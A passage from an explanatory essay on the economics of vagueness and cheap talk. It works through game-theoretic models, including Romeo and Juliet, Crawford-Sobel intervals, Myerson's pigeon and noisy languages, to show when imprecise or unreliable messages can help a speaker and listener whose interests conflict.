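Lipman's theorem assumes that the listener knows the speaker's strategy. Van Deemter drops this assumption because he thinks people can never fully agree on words for things like color and height. Even the pigments in their eyes differ, so one person can tell apart two shades that look the same to another.

Van Deemter borrows an example from Rohit Parikh, in which Ann asks Bob to find her book on topology and tells him that it is blue. Ann and Bob each have a sharp idea of "blue", but not the same one. The hint still saves Bob time if the two ideas overlap enough. But if Bob would not call this book blue, he first looks through all the books he does call blue, then through the rest in no particular order. He would do better to try the borderline blue ones next, just as van Deemter's Emperor did better by searching the clearly tall eunuchs before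 the borderline ones.

Van Deemter proves that ranking can help even more. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, in five pairs of different heights, and a witness would call the members of each pair "tall" with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, from the tallest pair down. With no description, the searcher checks 5.5 people on average. If the searcher hears "tall" and starts with the tallest four, in any order, the average falls to 4.3. It falls to about 4.1 if the searcher treats the middle pair as borderline and checks them before the shortest four, and to 3.9 if the searcher goes strictly from tallest to shortest.

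One might object that Bob could keep his sharp definition and still search in order of blueness, since he knows that other people draw the line elsewhere. Van Deemter answers that knowing this already amounts to understanding the word as vague. This answer makes his claim easier to accept but also weaker, because the searcher benefits from knowing that usage varies, and usage could vary even if every witness had an exact cutoff.

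Frazee and Beaver, in *Vagueness is Rational Under Uncertainty*, treat both differences in usage and errors of perception as noise. They imagine that a malevolent nature disrupts communication by distorting everything the speaker has ever seen, so when she says that Xena is tall, she may be wrong about both Xena's height and what counts as tall. She and the listener look for the way of talking that preserves the most information under the worst noise nature can create. Results from information theory guarantee that some information gets through if the noise is limited. The listener learns something about Xena's height if he knows that she is a warrior princess, but he may learn nothing if he thinks that warrior princesses are a kind of flower.

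In Frazee and Beaver's model, the speaker and listener share the same interests, and the only conflict is between them and nature, which adds noise to what they say. Frazee and Beaver compare this to "talking to a noisy version of yourself". They call a claim vague if it leaves the listener unable to tell whether some heights are compatible with it. Even the best way of communicating through noise leaves such doubts, so it follows almost immediately that rational people will speak vaguely, though they would be better off without the noise.

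None of these accounts depends on a conflict between speaker and listener. The woman at the party has nothing to hide from her friend, and the Emperor's witness wants him to catch the thief. So people who share an interest can have good reason to use and understand vague words when they are unsure of the facts or of each other's usage. But they would do at least as well with a precise language if they could agree on one and use it just as easily.

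## What changes when the speaker's interests differ from the listener's?

Lipman's theorem assumes that the speaker and listener want to maximize the same payoff. When their interests differ, the language that would serve them best may give one of them a reason to cheat, in which case they cannot keep to it. A vaguer language can remove that reason, so they may be able to keep to it even when they could not keep to a precise one.

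### Romeo and Juliet

De Jaegher and van Rooij show this with a small game. Juliet either loves Romeo or is merely fond of him, with equal probability, and only she knows which. After hearing her, Romeo can treat her as someone who loves him, treat her as a friend, or act in a way that allows for both. In each cell below, Juliet's payoff comes first and Romeo's second.

| | Romeo acts as if she loves him | Romeo acts as if she is a friend | Romeo allows for both |
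|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet loves him | 3, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Juliet is merely fond of him | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | −1, 2 |

Romeo wants to match his behavior to Juliet's feelings. She wants him to act as if she loves him whether or not she does, and she dislikes it most when he allows for both possibilities.

If Juliet always told the truth and Romeo believed her, she would average 1.5 and he would get 3. But when she is merely fond of him, she gets 0 for admitting it and 1 for saying "I love you", so she would say "I love you" whatever she felt. Romeo would then learn nothing, so he would allow for both, which gives him 2, while either of the other actions gives him only 1.5. In this babbling outcome, Juliet averages −0.5.

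With only two states, a precise language either distinguishes them or does not. One that distinguishes them cannot be sustained in equilibrium here, so the only equilibrium with a precise language is babbling, where messages carry no information about the state.

There is also a mixed equilibrium. When Juliet loves Romeo, she always says "I love you". When she is merely fond of him, she says "I like you" half the time and "I love you" the other half. If she says "I like you", Romeo treats her as a friend. If she says "I love you", half the time he acts as though she loves him, and the other half he acts in a way that allows for both love and fondness.

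To check Romeo's side, suppose he hears "I love you". By Bayes' rule, the probability that she means it is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

Acting on it is then worth 2/3 × 3 = 2 to the listener. Allowing for both is also worth 2, while treating the speaker as a friend is worth 1. He is therefore indifferent between the first two, which are the actions he mixes.

When Juliet is merely fond of Romeo, saying "I love you" gets her 1 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages 0, the same as saying "I like you". When she loves him, "I love you" is worth 1.5 and "I like you" only 1, so she tells the truth.

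| | Juliet's average | Romeo's average | Is it an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet is always honest and Romeo believes her | 1.5 | 3 | No |
| Juliet sometimes says "I love you" out of fondness | 0.75 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Babbling | −0.5 | 2 | Yes |

The speaker and the listener both do better in the mixed equilibrium than under babbling. Lipman defines a vague language as one in which the speaker mixes, so vagueness in his sense has value here.

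### Where Lipman's proof fails

The proof starts from the pair of strategies with the highest payoff, which must be an equilibrium because neither party can improve on it. In this game, the combined payoff is highest when Juliet is honest and her listener believes her, but this is not an equilibrium because Juliet can gain by lying.

One could try to rescue the proof by removing the randomness from the mixed equilibrium. Juliet mixes two pure strategies, being honest every time and saying "I love you" every time, and each earns her 0.75 against Romeo's half-trusting strategy, as the proof requires. But Romeo adjusts to whichever one she plays. If she is always honest, he can be certain when he hears "I love you", so he acts on it every time and gets 3 instead of 2. A merely fond Juliet then gains by lying. If she always says "I love you", he goes back to allowing for both possibilities, and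 they are babbling again.

When Romeo and Juliet shared a payoff, neither could have gained by changing strategy, because they already earned the highest payoff available. In this example their interests differ, and the arrangement depends on Juliet sometimes lying and sometimes telling the truth. Her occasional lies keep Romeo in doubt, and his doubt makes lying unattractive enough that she is honest the rest of the time.

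This may not be vagueness. "I love you" fits one state better than the other without ruling either out, which is how Lipman represents "tall". But most people would say that when Juliet is merely fond of Romeo, she is lying half the time, and Égré and Spector would presumably call this a vague use of words that are clear enough. The game shows that Lipman's theorem does not extend to conflicting interests, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why anyone needs borderline cases.

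### Can anyone mix in exactly the right proportions?

De Jaegher and van Rooij find the mixed equilibrium unsatisfactory because Juliet has to lie exactly half the time when she is merely fond of Romeo, even though she doesn't care which words she uses then. If she lied 40% of the time, "I love you" would be true with probability 0.71, acting on it would be worth 2.14 to Romeo, and he would trust her every time. If she lied 60% of the time, acting on it would be worth only 1.88 and he would never trust her. Each has to choose the proportion that makes the other indifferent, although neither gains by getting it right.

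The usual answer goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who argued in 1973 that a mixed strategy can represent small differences between people. Suppose there are many Juliets, half of whom slightly dislike lying and half of whom slightly enjoy it, and many Romeos, half of whom are slightly more trusting than the payoffs warrant and half slightly less. If half of the Romeos act on "I love you", a merely fond Juliet finds both statements equally good apart from her feelings about lying. She therefore lies if she enjoys it and tells the truth if she doesn't, so half of the fond Juliets lie. "I love you" is then true two times in three, and at that rate each Romeo acts on it only if he is one of the more trusting ones. Everybody has a definite preference, so nobody needs to toss a coin. But a Romeo who can't tell what sort of Juliet he has met is in the same position as before.

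In Lipman's example, the speaker's usage depends on where she grew up, but she could ignore that private fact without loss because she and the listener want the same thing. In the Romeo and Juliet example, where their interests differ, the variation matters because no Romeo could learn anything from Juliet if every Juliet followed the same fixed rule.

Harsanyi's answer may not work for every cheap talk game. Wolitzky points to games in which the speaker wants the same thing in every state, like a seller who only wants to make the sale. Such a speaker has to vary her message with a state she doesn't care about, and if she has a slight private preference among the listener's actions, that preference, rather than the state, may determine her message. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2025) found that in such games with two states, some equilibria disappear if the speaker cares even slightly about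 the state, but one of those that remain always gives her the best outcome she could get. Harsanyi's answer is more plausible for the Romeo and Juliet game, because a Juliet in love clearly prefers to say so, and slight private preferences can affect only what she says when she is merely fond.

De Jaegher and van Rooij still object that a game with a population of Juliets is different from the one they started with. They want to know how a single Juliet and a single Romeo could communicate without such a delicate balance.

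### Saying less instead of mixing

One way for Juliet to communicate despite this conflict is to be less specific. De Jaegher and van Rooij add a third state, in which she neither loves nor likes Romeo, and a fourth action, in which he acts as if she feels neither. Both of them want that action in the third state. Juliet can now say "Either I love you or I like you" in the first two states, and say that she feels neither in the third. Romeo responds to the first statement by allowing for both possibilities. Juliet would prefer him to act as if she loves him, but her only other message would make him act as if she feels neither, which is worse for her.

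They call this strategic generality. The language is coarse but not vague, because each statement has an exact meaning and Juliet uses a pure strategy. It leaves out the part of the conversation where she would be tempted to lie and keeps the part where the two agree, but it cannot distinguish love from fondness. De Jaegher and van Rooij note that a vaguer language can sometimes do better in the same game by also conveying something about that difference.

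### How a biased speaker divides a range

Crawford and Sobel (1982) developed this idea in *Strategic Information Transmission* for a state that can lie anywhere in a range. The usual version uses the equally likely states and squared losses described earlier. When the state is t, the listener wants the action t and the speaker wants t + b.

If the bias b is 0.12, the speaker will not honestly report the exact state. If the listener believed her, the speaker would report 0.52 when the state was 0.4. If the listener knew this and subtracted 0.12, the speaker would add 0.24 instead, and so on.

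Intervals can work because the speaker, in choosing a message, chooses the action it produces. Suppose there are two such actions. She prefers the one closer to t + b, so she chooses the lower action for all states below some boundary and the higher one for all states above it. Each message therefore covers an unbroken interval. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form for a broader class of payoffs than squared loss.

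The boundaries follow from one condition. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) writes out the steps for this version of the model, which it uses as a benchmark for language models. Suppose two neighboring intervals run from x to y and from y to z.

1. The listener's best action is the middle of the interval, so the two actions are (x + y)/2 and (y + z)/2.
2. A speaker whose state is exactly y must find them equally good. If she preferred one, so would speakers just across the boundary, and they would switch messages.
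3. Her ideal action, y + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two actions:

y + b = (x + 2y + z)/4

4. Rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to 1:

N × L + 2b × N × (N − 1) = 1

L = (1 − 2b × N × (N − 1)) / N

The lowest interval must have a positive length, which requires N(N − 1) to be less than 1/(2b). The largest possible number of intervals is therefore

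N = −1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number

With a bias b of 0.12, 1/(2b) is about 4.17. N intervals are possible only if N(N − 1) is less than this, so there can be two intervals (2 × 1 = 2) but not three (3 × 2 = 6). The lower interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, so the speaker can say only whether the state is between 0 and 0.26 or between 0.26 and 1. The listener responds with the midpoint, 0.13 or 0.63. When the state is exactly 0.26, the speaker wants 0.38, which is 0.25 from either response, and so is indifferent between them.

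The two intervals are unequal because equal ones would give some speakers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the parties divided the range in half, with actions 0.25 and 0.75. A speaker whose state was 0.45 would want 0.57, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so she would claim to be in the upper half. The boundary has to move down until speakers just below it no longer want to exaggerate. A speaker who wants the listener to overestimate can therefore be fairly precise about low states, where she has less reason to lie, but must be much less precise about high ones.

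| Bias | Most intervals possible | Boundaries between them | Listener's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

The last row is babbling, where messages convey no information. With a bias of 0.12, moving from babbling to two coarse messages reduces the listener's expected loss from 0.0833 to 0.0352 and the speaker's from 0.0977 to 0.0496. Both would gain more if the speaker could commit in advance to exact honesty, which would reduce the listener's loss to zero and the speaker's to 0.0144. Coarse messages are the best this pair can achieve by talking once, but that does not mean they are better than precise ones.

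### Will they use the best language available?

Any smaller number of intervals also gives an equilibrium, down to one interval (babbling). Sobel and Crawford showed that, under some further assumptions, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals when they compare them before the speaker learns the state. They also showed that the listener does better in that equilibrium as the two parties' interests move closer together. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but they repaired the proof and the theorem still holds. The mistakes don't affect the version with uniform states, because the formula for L gives the intervals directly.

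Both parties may prefer an equilibrium and still not reach it. Wolitzky describes a test by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel that gives a further reason to expect the most informative one. A speaker with an upward bias should be able to convince the listener that the state is 0, because nobody with a higher state would want to pretend that. With a bias of 0.12, a speaker at 0 wants the action 0.12. She gets 0.5 under babbling and would get 0 by revealing the state, which is much closer to what she wants, so babbling fails the test. In the equilibrium with two intervals she already gets 0.13 and has no reason to reveal the state. When states are uniform and losses squared, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes the test.

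Precise communication is sometimes possible despite a conflict of interest. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If the speaker's bias is 3/16 and the true state is 0, she would rather have the listener believe 1/4, so she would not report honestly. But if her bias were below 1/8, the next state up would be further from what she wants the listener to believe than the truth is, so she could report the exact state. Coarse messages become necessary when the states are close enough together, relative to her bias, that she would gain from a small lie.

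### Why might a central bank announce only a range?

Stein (1989), in *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, applied the model to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Fed has private information about its future policies that people want. But it also wants to influence their expectations, so they have reason to doubt any precise statement of its goals. Stein argued that the Fed can still credibly announce a range in which those goals lie.

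Haubrich's *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy* explains the argument with a simpler example about a bank and its regulator. The regulator prefers a level of risk between 0 and 1 that the bank doesn't know, and the bank wants to take 1/24 more risk than that. If the regulator named an exact figure, it would understate its preference to compensate, and the bank would realize this. So the regulator announces only whether its preferred risk is low (below 1/2), medium (1/2 to 5/6) or high (above 5/6).

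Suppose the regulator's preferred risk is 0.6. After hearing "medium", the bank guesses 2/3, adds 1/24 and settles on about 0.71, more than the regulator wants. But after hearing "low" it would settle on about 0.29, which is much further from 0.6. The regulator would tell a small lie if it could, but the available words only allow large ones. The intervals in this example are shortest at the top of the range because the listener, not the speaker, wants the higher number.

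Haubrich stresses that the regulator wants to inform the bank but cannot do so exactly. This explanation of official imprecision doesn't assume that the regulator is hiding incompetence or misconduct.

The weak point, which Haubrich takes from the economist John Conlon, is that the regulator could tell a small lie. Instead of "medium", it could announce "between 5/12 and 5/6". If the bank believed this, it would choose 0.67 instead of 0.71, which the regulator would prefer. The regulator would therefore be tempted to shade its announcements, the bank would learn to correct for the shading, and the three categories would break down.

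The categories survive if the bank reacts to an unfamiliar announcement in a way the regulator dislikes, such as becoming far too cautious, or if it treats the announcement as one of the usual three messages. Either response is consistent with equilibrium, because cheap talk means whatever the listener takes it to mean. But both are hard to expect from a public that understands ordinary numbers. Conlon points out that small changes in wording must change expectations either a lot or not at all. Haubrich adds that this is harder to sustain when many banks with different appetites for risk are listening.

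### Coarse messages are still not vague

Blume and Board quote Stein's remark that people often complain that the Fed's statements are "vague, or difficult to interpret". Stein's theory explains why the Fed might give a range, but a range isn't difficult to interpret, because the listener in the model knows exactly which states each message covers. By Lipman's standard, "between 0.26 and 1" is as precise as "above six feet". Sobel and Crawford describe their speaker as introducing "noise" into her signal, but they mean only that she reports an interval instead of a number.

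The parties also cannot make these messages vague by mixing, as Romeo and Juliet do. Romeo mixes because two different actions are equally good for him when he is two-thirds sure of Juliet's love. A listener with squared losses always has a single best action, which equals the average state given the message. Lipman points out that such a listener never mixes, and that the speaker can then almost never mix either.

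Suppose the speaker has a bias of 0.12 and tries to blur the boundary between her two messages by tossing a coin to choose one whenever the state is between 0.2 and 0.32. The listener's best responses shift only slightly, to about 0.137 and 0.628. The speaker wants an action of 0.34 when the state is 0.22, which is closer to the lower response, and 0.42 when the state is 0.3, which is closer to the higher one, so she is unwilling to toss the coin in either state. She would be willing only at about 0.262, and the probability of that exact state is zero.

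The boundary therefore becomes sharp again, even though the speaker and listener have different interests. Vague messages can help them only if the vagueness comes from something other than their own strategies, such as a language that the listener sometimes misunderstands.

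## How can an unreliable language make honest talk possible?

The game theorist Roger Myerson imagined two people who communicate by carrier pigeon and do better when the pigeon often gets lost than when it always arrives. Blume and colleagues trace the idea to his 1991 book. Myerson (1987) had already described an example by Joseph Farrell, in *Incentive Constraints and Optimal Communication Systems*, where nothing of substance can be communicated without some noise.

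### A pigeon that arrives half the time

*An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007), a post on the economist Eric Rasmusen's website, gives the payoffs for the version in Myerson's *Communication, correlated equilibria and incentive compatibility* (1994). States A and B are equally likely. The speaker knows which is the true state, and the listener chooses X, Y or Z. The speaker's payoff is listed first.

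| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

X suits the listener in state A, Z suits him in state B, and Y is a compromise. If he learns nothing, Y is worth 2 to him and X and Z are worth 1.5 each, so he chooses Y. The speaker then gets 0 in state A and 2 in state B, or 1 on average.

Suppose first that every message arrives. If the speaker were honest and the listener believed her, he would choose X in state A and Z in state B. But in state B she would pretend that the state was A, because she would get 1 for pretending and 0 for honesty.

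Occasional lying allowed some communication between Romeo and Juliet, but it can't here. In state A the speaker always sends whichever message makes the listener lean more toward X. She could only send any other message in state B, so he would respond to it with Z, the action she likes least in that state. She would never send it, so her messages convey no information about the state.

Now suppose she can communicate only by sending a pigeon, which arrives half the time. She sends it in state A and keeps it home in state B. The listener chooses X if a pigeon arrives and Y if none does.

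A pigeon can only mean state A, so X is clearly his best answer to it. If no pigeon arrives, either the state is B or the pigeon got lost. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state A is then

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3

At that probability, Y is worth 2 to him, Z is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2, and X is worth 1, so he can't do better than Y.

The speaker has no reason to depart from the plan in either state. In state A, sending the pigeon gets her 2 or 0 with equal chances, an average of 1, while keeping it at home gets her 0. In state B, keeping it at home gets her 2, while sending it would get her 1 or 2 with equal chances, an average of 1.5. Her average payoff under the plan is 1.5, up from 1. The listener gets 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so his average rises from 2 to 2.25.

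The lost pigeons help because they leave the listener unsure what silence means. If pigeons always arrived, silence would prove that the state was B, and he would respond with Z. Since silence might also mean a lost pigeon, he chooses the compromise instead. The speaker wants the compromise in state B, so she no longer needs to lie to get it.

Half is also the highest arrival rate at which this plan works. Suppose the speaker sent a second pigeon in state A to be safe, so that at least one arrived three times in four. A listener who expected this would think state A only 20% likely when he heard nothing. Z would then be worth 2.4 to him, so he would choose it, and the speaker would therefore no longer stay silent in state B.

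The pigeon couldn't help without the compromise action. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) proves that when the listener has only two actions, a mediator can't improve on what the parties could achieve by talking back and forth. A mediator can do everything an unreliable pigeon does by randomly withholding messages, so the pigeon can't improve on such talk either.

### Replacing some messages at random

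Blume and colleagues add the same idea to Crawford and Sobel's model. The speaker sends a number between 0 and 1, but with a fixed probability, called the error rate, a random number replaces it without the listener knowing.

With a bias of 0.3, the only equilibrium without noise is babbling, which gives the listener an expected loss of 0.0833. Suppose the speaker tries to do better by reporting whether the state is below or above 0.133. The listener would respond to "low" with 0.067 and to "high" with 0.567, the midpoints of the two intervals. But a speaker whose state is 0.1 wants 0.4, which is closer to 0.567, so she says "high". Only speakers below 0.017 would still say "low". If the listener took that into account, his responses would fall to about 0.008 and 0.508, and then even a speaker in state 0, who wants 0.3, would say "high".

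Now let 7/52 of messages (about 13.5%) go wrong. The speaker and listener agree on one number, say 0.9, that the speaker sends in every state above 2/15 (about 0.133). In every lower state, she picks some other number at random.

The chance that an error produces exactly 0.9 is zero. So a listener who receives 0.9 knows that the state is above 0.133, and he chooses the midpoint, 0.567. Any other number could be a genuine message from a low state or an error. Bayes' rule weighs the two possibilities:

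- The state is below 0.133 and the message gets through with probability 0.133 × 0.865 = 0.115. The average state is then 0.067.
- An error occurs with probability 0.135. It can happen in any state, so the average state is then 0.5.

The listener therefore receives a number other than 0.9 a quarter of the time, and more than half of these numbers are errors. His best action is the average state, given that he has received one:

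(0.115 × 0.067 + 0.135 × 0.5) / 0.25 = 0.30

The speaker can't affect what happens when an error occurs, so she compares only the two responses she can bring about, 0.30 and 0.567. At the boundary she wants 0.133 + 0.3 = 0.433, halfway between them. She prefers 0.30 below the boundary and 0.567 above it, so she uses the language as intended in every state.

After receiving 0.9, the listener expects to lose 0.0626. After any other number he expects to lose 0.0922, which is more than under babbling, but this happens only a quarter of the time:

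0.75 × 0.0626 + 0.25 × 0.0922 = 0.070

The listener's expected loss falls by 0.0133, from 0.0833 to 0.070. The speaker's expected loss is still the listener's plus the square of the bias, so it falls by the same amount, from 0.173 to 0.160.

In the Crawford-Sobel analysis, speaker and listener could not blur the boundary between two messages by tossing coins, but errors do blur it, at least on one side. The number 0.9 has a sharp meaning. Every low state produces one of the other numbers, and each higher state does so 13.5% of the time, so those numbers make low states more likely without ruling out any state. "Short" works somewhat like this, but people become steadily less likely to call a man short as his height increases, whereas the probability of such a number drops once, at 0.133, and is the same for all higher states.

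### Why the errors reduce the temptation to exaggerate

A listener who knows that a message may be an error moves his response toward 0.5, the action he would choose if he knew nothing. For a low message this means moving up, as the speaker wants. In the example, the response to a low message rises from 0.067 to 0.30. A speaker in state 0.1 wants 0.4, so she now prefers the honest message to exaggerating.

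For high messages, the same correction would hurt the speaker by lowering a response she already finds too low. Using only one number for all the high states avoids this. Blume and colleagues call the arrangement front-loading because speakers in the lowest interval use nearly all the available messages.

They also describe a simpler way to get the same result, in which messages sometimes get lost instead of garbled. The speaker sends a letter in states above 0.133 and nothing in lower states. If 13.5% of letters go missing, a listener who receives no letter should choose 0.30, just as before. This version shows how close the model is to Myerson's.

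The effect of noise depends on which message the errors resemble. If the speaker instead used a single number for the low states and all the others for the high ones, every error would look like a claim that the state was high. The listener's response to the low number would stay at the midpoint of the low interval, and with a bias of 0.3 there would again be no boundary at which the speaker was indifferent. Noise can therefore make a biased speaker honest only if a listener who hears a low claim is unsure whether the speaker really made it.

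The listener also has to stay unsure whether a message was garbled. If he could tell, he would ignore the garbled messages and take the genuine low ones at face value, and the speaker would go back to exaggerating.

Blume and colleagues separate the benefit of noise from its harms, using a bias of 0.1 and an error rate of 1 in 126. The last column below shows the same calculation for a bias of 0.3. All figures are the listener's expected loss.

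| | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best equilibrium without noise | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Speaker uses the intervals from the noisy language, with no errors | 0.0280 | 0.0544 |
| Errors occur, but the listener can recognize them | 0.0285 | 0.0583 |
| Errors occur and the listener can't recognize them | 0.0300 | 0.0700 |

The two middle rows show what the listener would lose if the speaker kept to those intervals, even though the result is not an equilibrium. With a bias of 0.3, her more informative choice of messages would reduce his loss by 0.0289. Losing some messages outright takes away 0.0039 of that gain, and his doubt about the rest takes away another 0.0117. The doubt does more harm than the lost messages, but the speaker would not be honest without it.

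### The least loss that any kind of talk allows

Goltsman and colleagues proved that no other arrangement can reduce the listener's expected loss below 0.070, as long as he remains free to choose his own action. Their lower bound is b(1 − b)/3, where b is the bias, here 0.3. It applies to noisy languages, mediators and conversations with many rounds.

The proof combines the speaker's incentive conditions with the listener's. Let A(t) be the average action in state t, S(t) the speaker's expected loss in that state, and L the listener's expected loss over all states.

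1. The speaker always sends the message that is best for her. When the state rises slightly, her loss therefore changes at the same rate as if she had kept her message and only her ideal action had moved. That rate is −2(A(t) − t − b). Adding up the changes from state 0 and averaging over all states gives

average of S(t) = S(0) − 2 × ∫ (1 − t)(A(t) − t − b) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

2. The listener always chooses the average state given what he has heard. This makes the average action 1/2, and it makes the average of the action times the state equal to 1/3 − L. With these values, the integral in step 1 comes to L − b/2, so

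average of S(t) = S(0) − 2L + b

3. The speaker's average loss is also L + b², as in every equilibrium of this model. Setting the two expressions equal gives

L = (b(1 − b) + S(0)) / 3

Everything on the right except S(0) depends only on the bias, so the listener's loss is smallest when S(0) is zero. This happens when a speaker in the lowest state always gets exactly the action she wants. In the noisy language above, a speaker in state 0 wants 0.30 and gets it whether her message arrives or an error replaces it. Under babbling she gets 0.5 and loses 0.04, and the formula correctly gives a listener's loss of (0.21 + 0.04)/3 = 0.0833.

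The formula also shows when noise cannot help. With a bias of 1/8 and no noise, the best equilibrium has two intervals, from 0 to 1/4 and from 1/4 to 1. The listener answers the lower message with 1/8, which is what a speaker in state 0 wants. S(0) is therefore already zero, and noise could only do harm. The same is true with three intervals at a bias of 1/18 and with four at 1/32.

Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, show that at any level of bias b, the gap between plain talk and the bound is (1/(2N) − Nb)²/3, where N is the number of intervals in the best equilibrium without noise. The error rates below come from Blume and colleagues' formula for the best amount of noise.

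| Bias | Listener's loss without noise | Best error rate | Listener's loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.7% | 0.0245 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.2% | 0.0352 |
| 0.125 | 0.0365 | 0 | 0.0365 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 6.3% | 0.0533 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 10% | 0.0625 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 13.5% | 0.0700 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 19.6% | 0.0800 |

Noise helps most at a bias of 0.25, the point at which honest talk becomes impossible without it. There, it reduces the listener's loss by a quarter. At a bias of 0.12 it makes almost no difference, and from 0.5 upward no communication of any kind is possible.

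A noisy language can even let some speakers report the exact state. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the state is 0.1, so the speaker wants 0.2. If a quarter of the messages that report 0.1 are errors, the listener's best response is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2. His correction for errors cancels her bias, so she has no reason to misreport the state. Blume and colleagues show that if the error rate is more than twice the bias, there is an equilibrium in which speakers in a range of low states report the exact state, each using messages with the share of errors that cancels the bias.

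But this isn't the best language for either party. When an error occurs, a speaker in state 0 doesn't get the action she wanted, so S(0) is above zero and the listener's loss is above the bound. With noise, unlike in Crawford and Sobel's model, a language that draws finer distinctions can leave both parties worse off.

### Does the error rate have to be exactly right?

With a bias between 1/4 and 1/2, both parties can do better than babbling at any error rate above zero and below 100%. At a bias of 0.3, the listener's loss falls to 0.078 with an error rate of 1% and to 0.076 with a rate of 50%. So when the conflict is large enough to prevent informative communication without errors, the exact error rate matters little.

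When the conflict is smaller, front-loading helps over a much narrower range of error rates. At a bias of 0.1, plain talk already works fairly well, and front-loading beats it only if fewer than about 2.5% of messages go wrong. Above that rate, the information lost to errors outweighs the gain from extra honesty.

However, nobody needs to set the error rate if some messages are less reliable than others. Blume and colleagues consider a language in which the chance of error varies continuously from message to message. Speakers in high states can use messages whose error rate is close to the best one, and speakers in low states can use all the rest. If some message has the best rate, the parties can get as close as they like to the bound. This makes the result a little more plausible for natural language, where some phrases are much easier to misunderstand than others, although the parties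 still have to agree on an unusual way of using them.

The gain doesn't depend on squared losses either. Blume and colleagues say that noise can also help when losses rise in proportion to the size of the error. For a wider class of payoffs, they find that noise allows some communication when bias is slightly too high for communication without noise. This always benefits the listener but may not benefit the speaker.

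### What noise costs people who agree

If the bias is zero and every message arrives, the speaker can report the exact state and neither party loses anything. If the same 13.5% of messages go wrong and she still reports the exact state, the listener has to allow for errors, so he moves every response toward 0.5. The expected loss for each of them rises to about 0.021.

They would not keep talking like this, because the speaker knows the listener will discount what she says. In state 0.9, she would report something higher to get the response she wants. Even people who agree completely can't keep using their old language in the same way once it becomes unreliable.

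The speaker and listener can cut the loss by about half with a better code. In Blume and colleagues' version, the speaker uses only a tiny fraction of the possible messages but still has a different one for each state. A random number then almost never belongs to the code, so the listener can recognize errors, much as a check digit exposes a mistyped card number. He chooses the exact state when the message is genuine and 0.5 when it isn't. The loss falls to the error rate times 1/12, or about 0.011, and no language does better at that error rate.

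Any error makes a speaker and listener with aligned interests worse off, so *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* (2012), which studies such pairs, treats noise as an obstacle to communication. The unreliability that makes honest talk possible at a bias of 0.3 helps only because the speaker's and listener's interests conflict. They also need a code in which the listener can't tell low messages apart from errors, whereas people with aligned interests want errors to be easy to recognize.

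### Why noise is only second best

Reaching the bound means no other way of talking would help. The outcome can still be inefficient, because efficiency also considers outcomes that the parties can't reach by talking. In the pigeon game, choosing X in state A and Y in state B would give the speaker 2 and the listener 2.5, compared with 1.5 and 2.25 with the pigeon. Both would gain, but the listener would not choose Y if he knew the state was B.

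The October 2026 version of *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* shows that this kind of waste is typical of random outcomes. It proves that an efficient outcome must maximize the same weighted sum of the two parties' payoffs in every state. An efficient outcome can therefore randomize between two actions in a state only if both give the same weighted sum.

In cheap talk without noise, an outcome is random only if the speaker or the listener randomizes. A speaker who randomizes must be indifferent between the responses she might get, so the weighted sum can tie only if the listener happens to be indifferent between them too. If the listener randomizes, the speaker must likewise happen to be indifferent. A slight change in the payoffs would break this coincidence, so the paper's result is that random cheap talk outcomes are "generically" inefficient, meaning inefficient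 for all payoffs except a negligible set. Romeo and Juliet fit this result, since both would do better if she were always honest and he believed her.

That theorem doesn't directly cover the pigeon, because the randomness comes from the channel rather than from either party's strategy. A more general theorem in the same paper applies to random outcomes from any source. With two parties and two states, an outcome is generically inefficient if the number of actions that can occur in state A plus the number that can occur in state B is at least four. With the pigeon the total is only three (X or Y in state A, Y in state B), so the theorem leaves the case open. The outcome is still inefficient, because both parties prefer X to Y in state A and are both worse off whenever the pigeon is lost.

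The paper's results for a continuous range of states assume a finite number of actions, which excludes the model with squared losses, but the waste in that model can be calculated directly. In a state above 0.133, the listener chooses 0.567 if the message arrives and 0.30 if it doesn't, which averages 0.531. If he always chose 0.531 in those states, both parties would lose 0.007 less on average, because they dislike gambles. But a listener who received the message 0.9 and knew that no errors occurred would choose 0.567 instead, and the speaker would start to exaggerate again.

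The listener would do even better if he could commit in advance to a rule for choosing his action. Goltsman and colleagues show that when the bias is 0.3, his best rule is to let the speaker choose any action up to 0.7. She gets the action she wants in states below 0.4, and 0.7 in all others. His expected loss falls from 0.070 under the best noise to 0.054, and hers falls from 0.160 to 0.072. Goltsman and colleagues also prove that adding randomness to the rule would not improve it.

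### When precision hurts for a different reason

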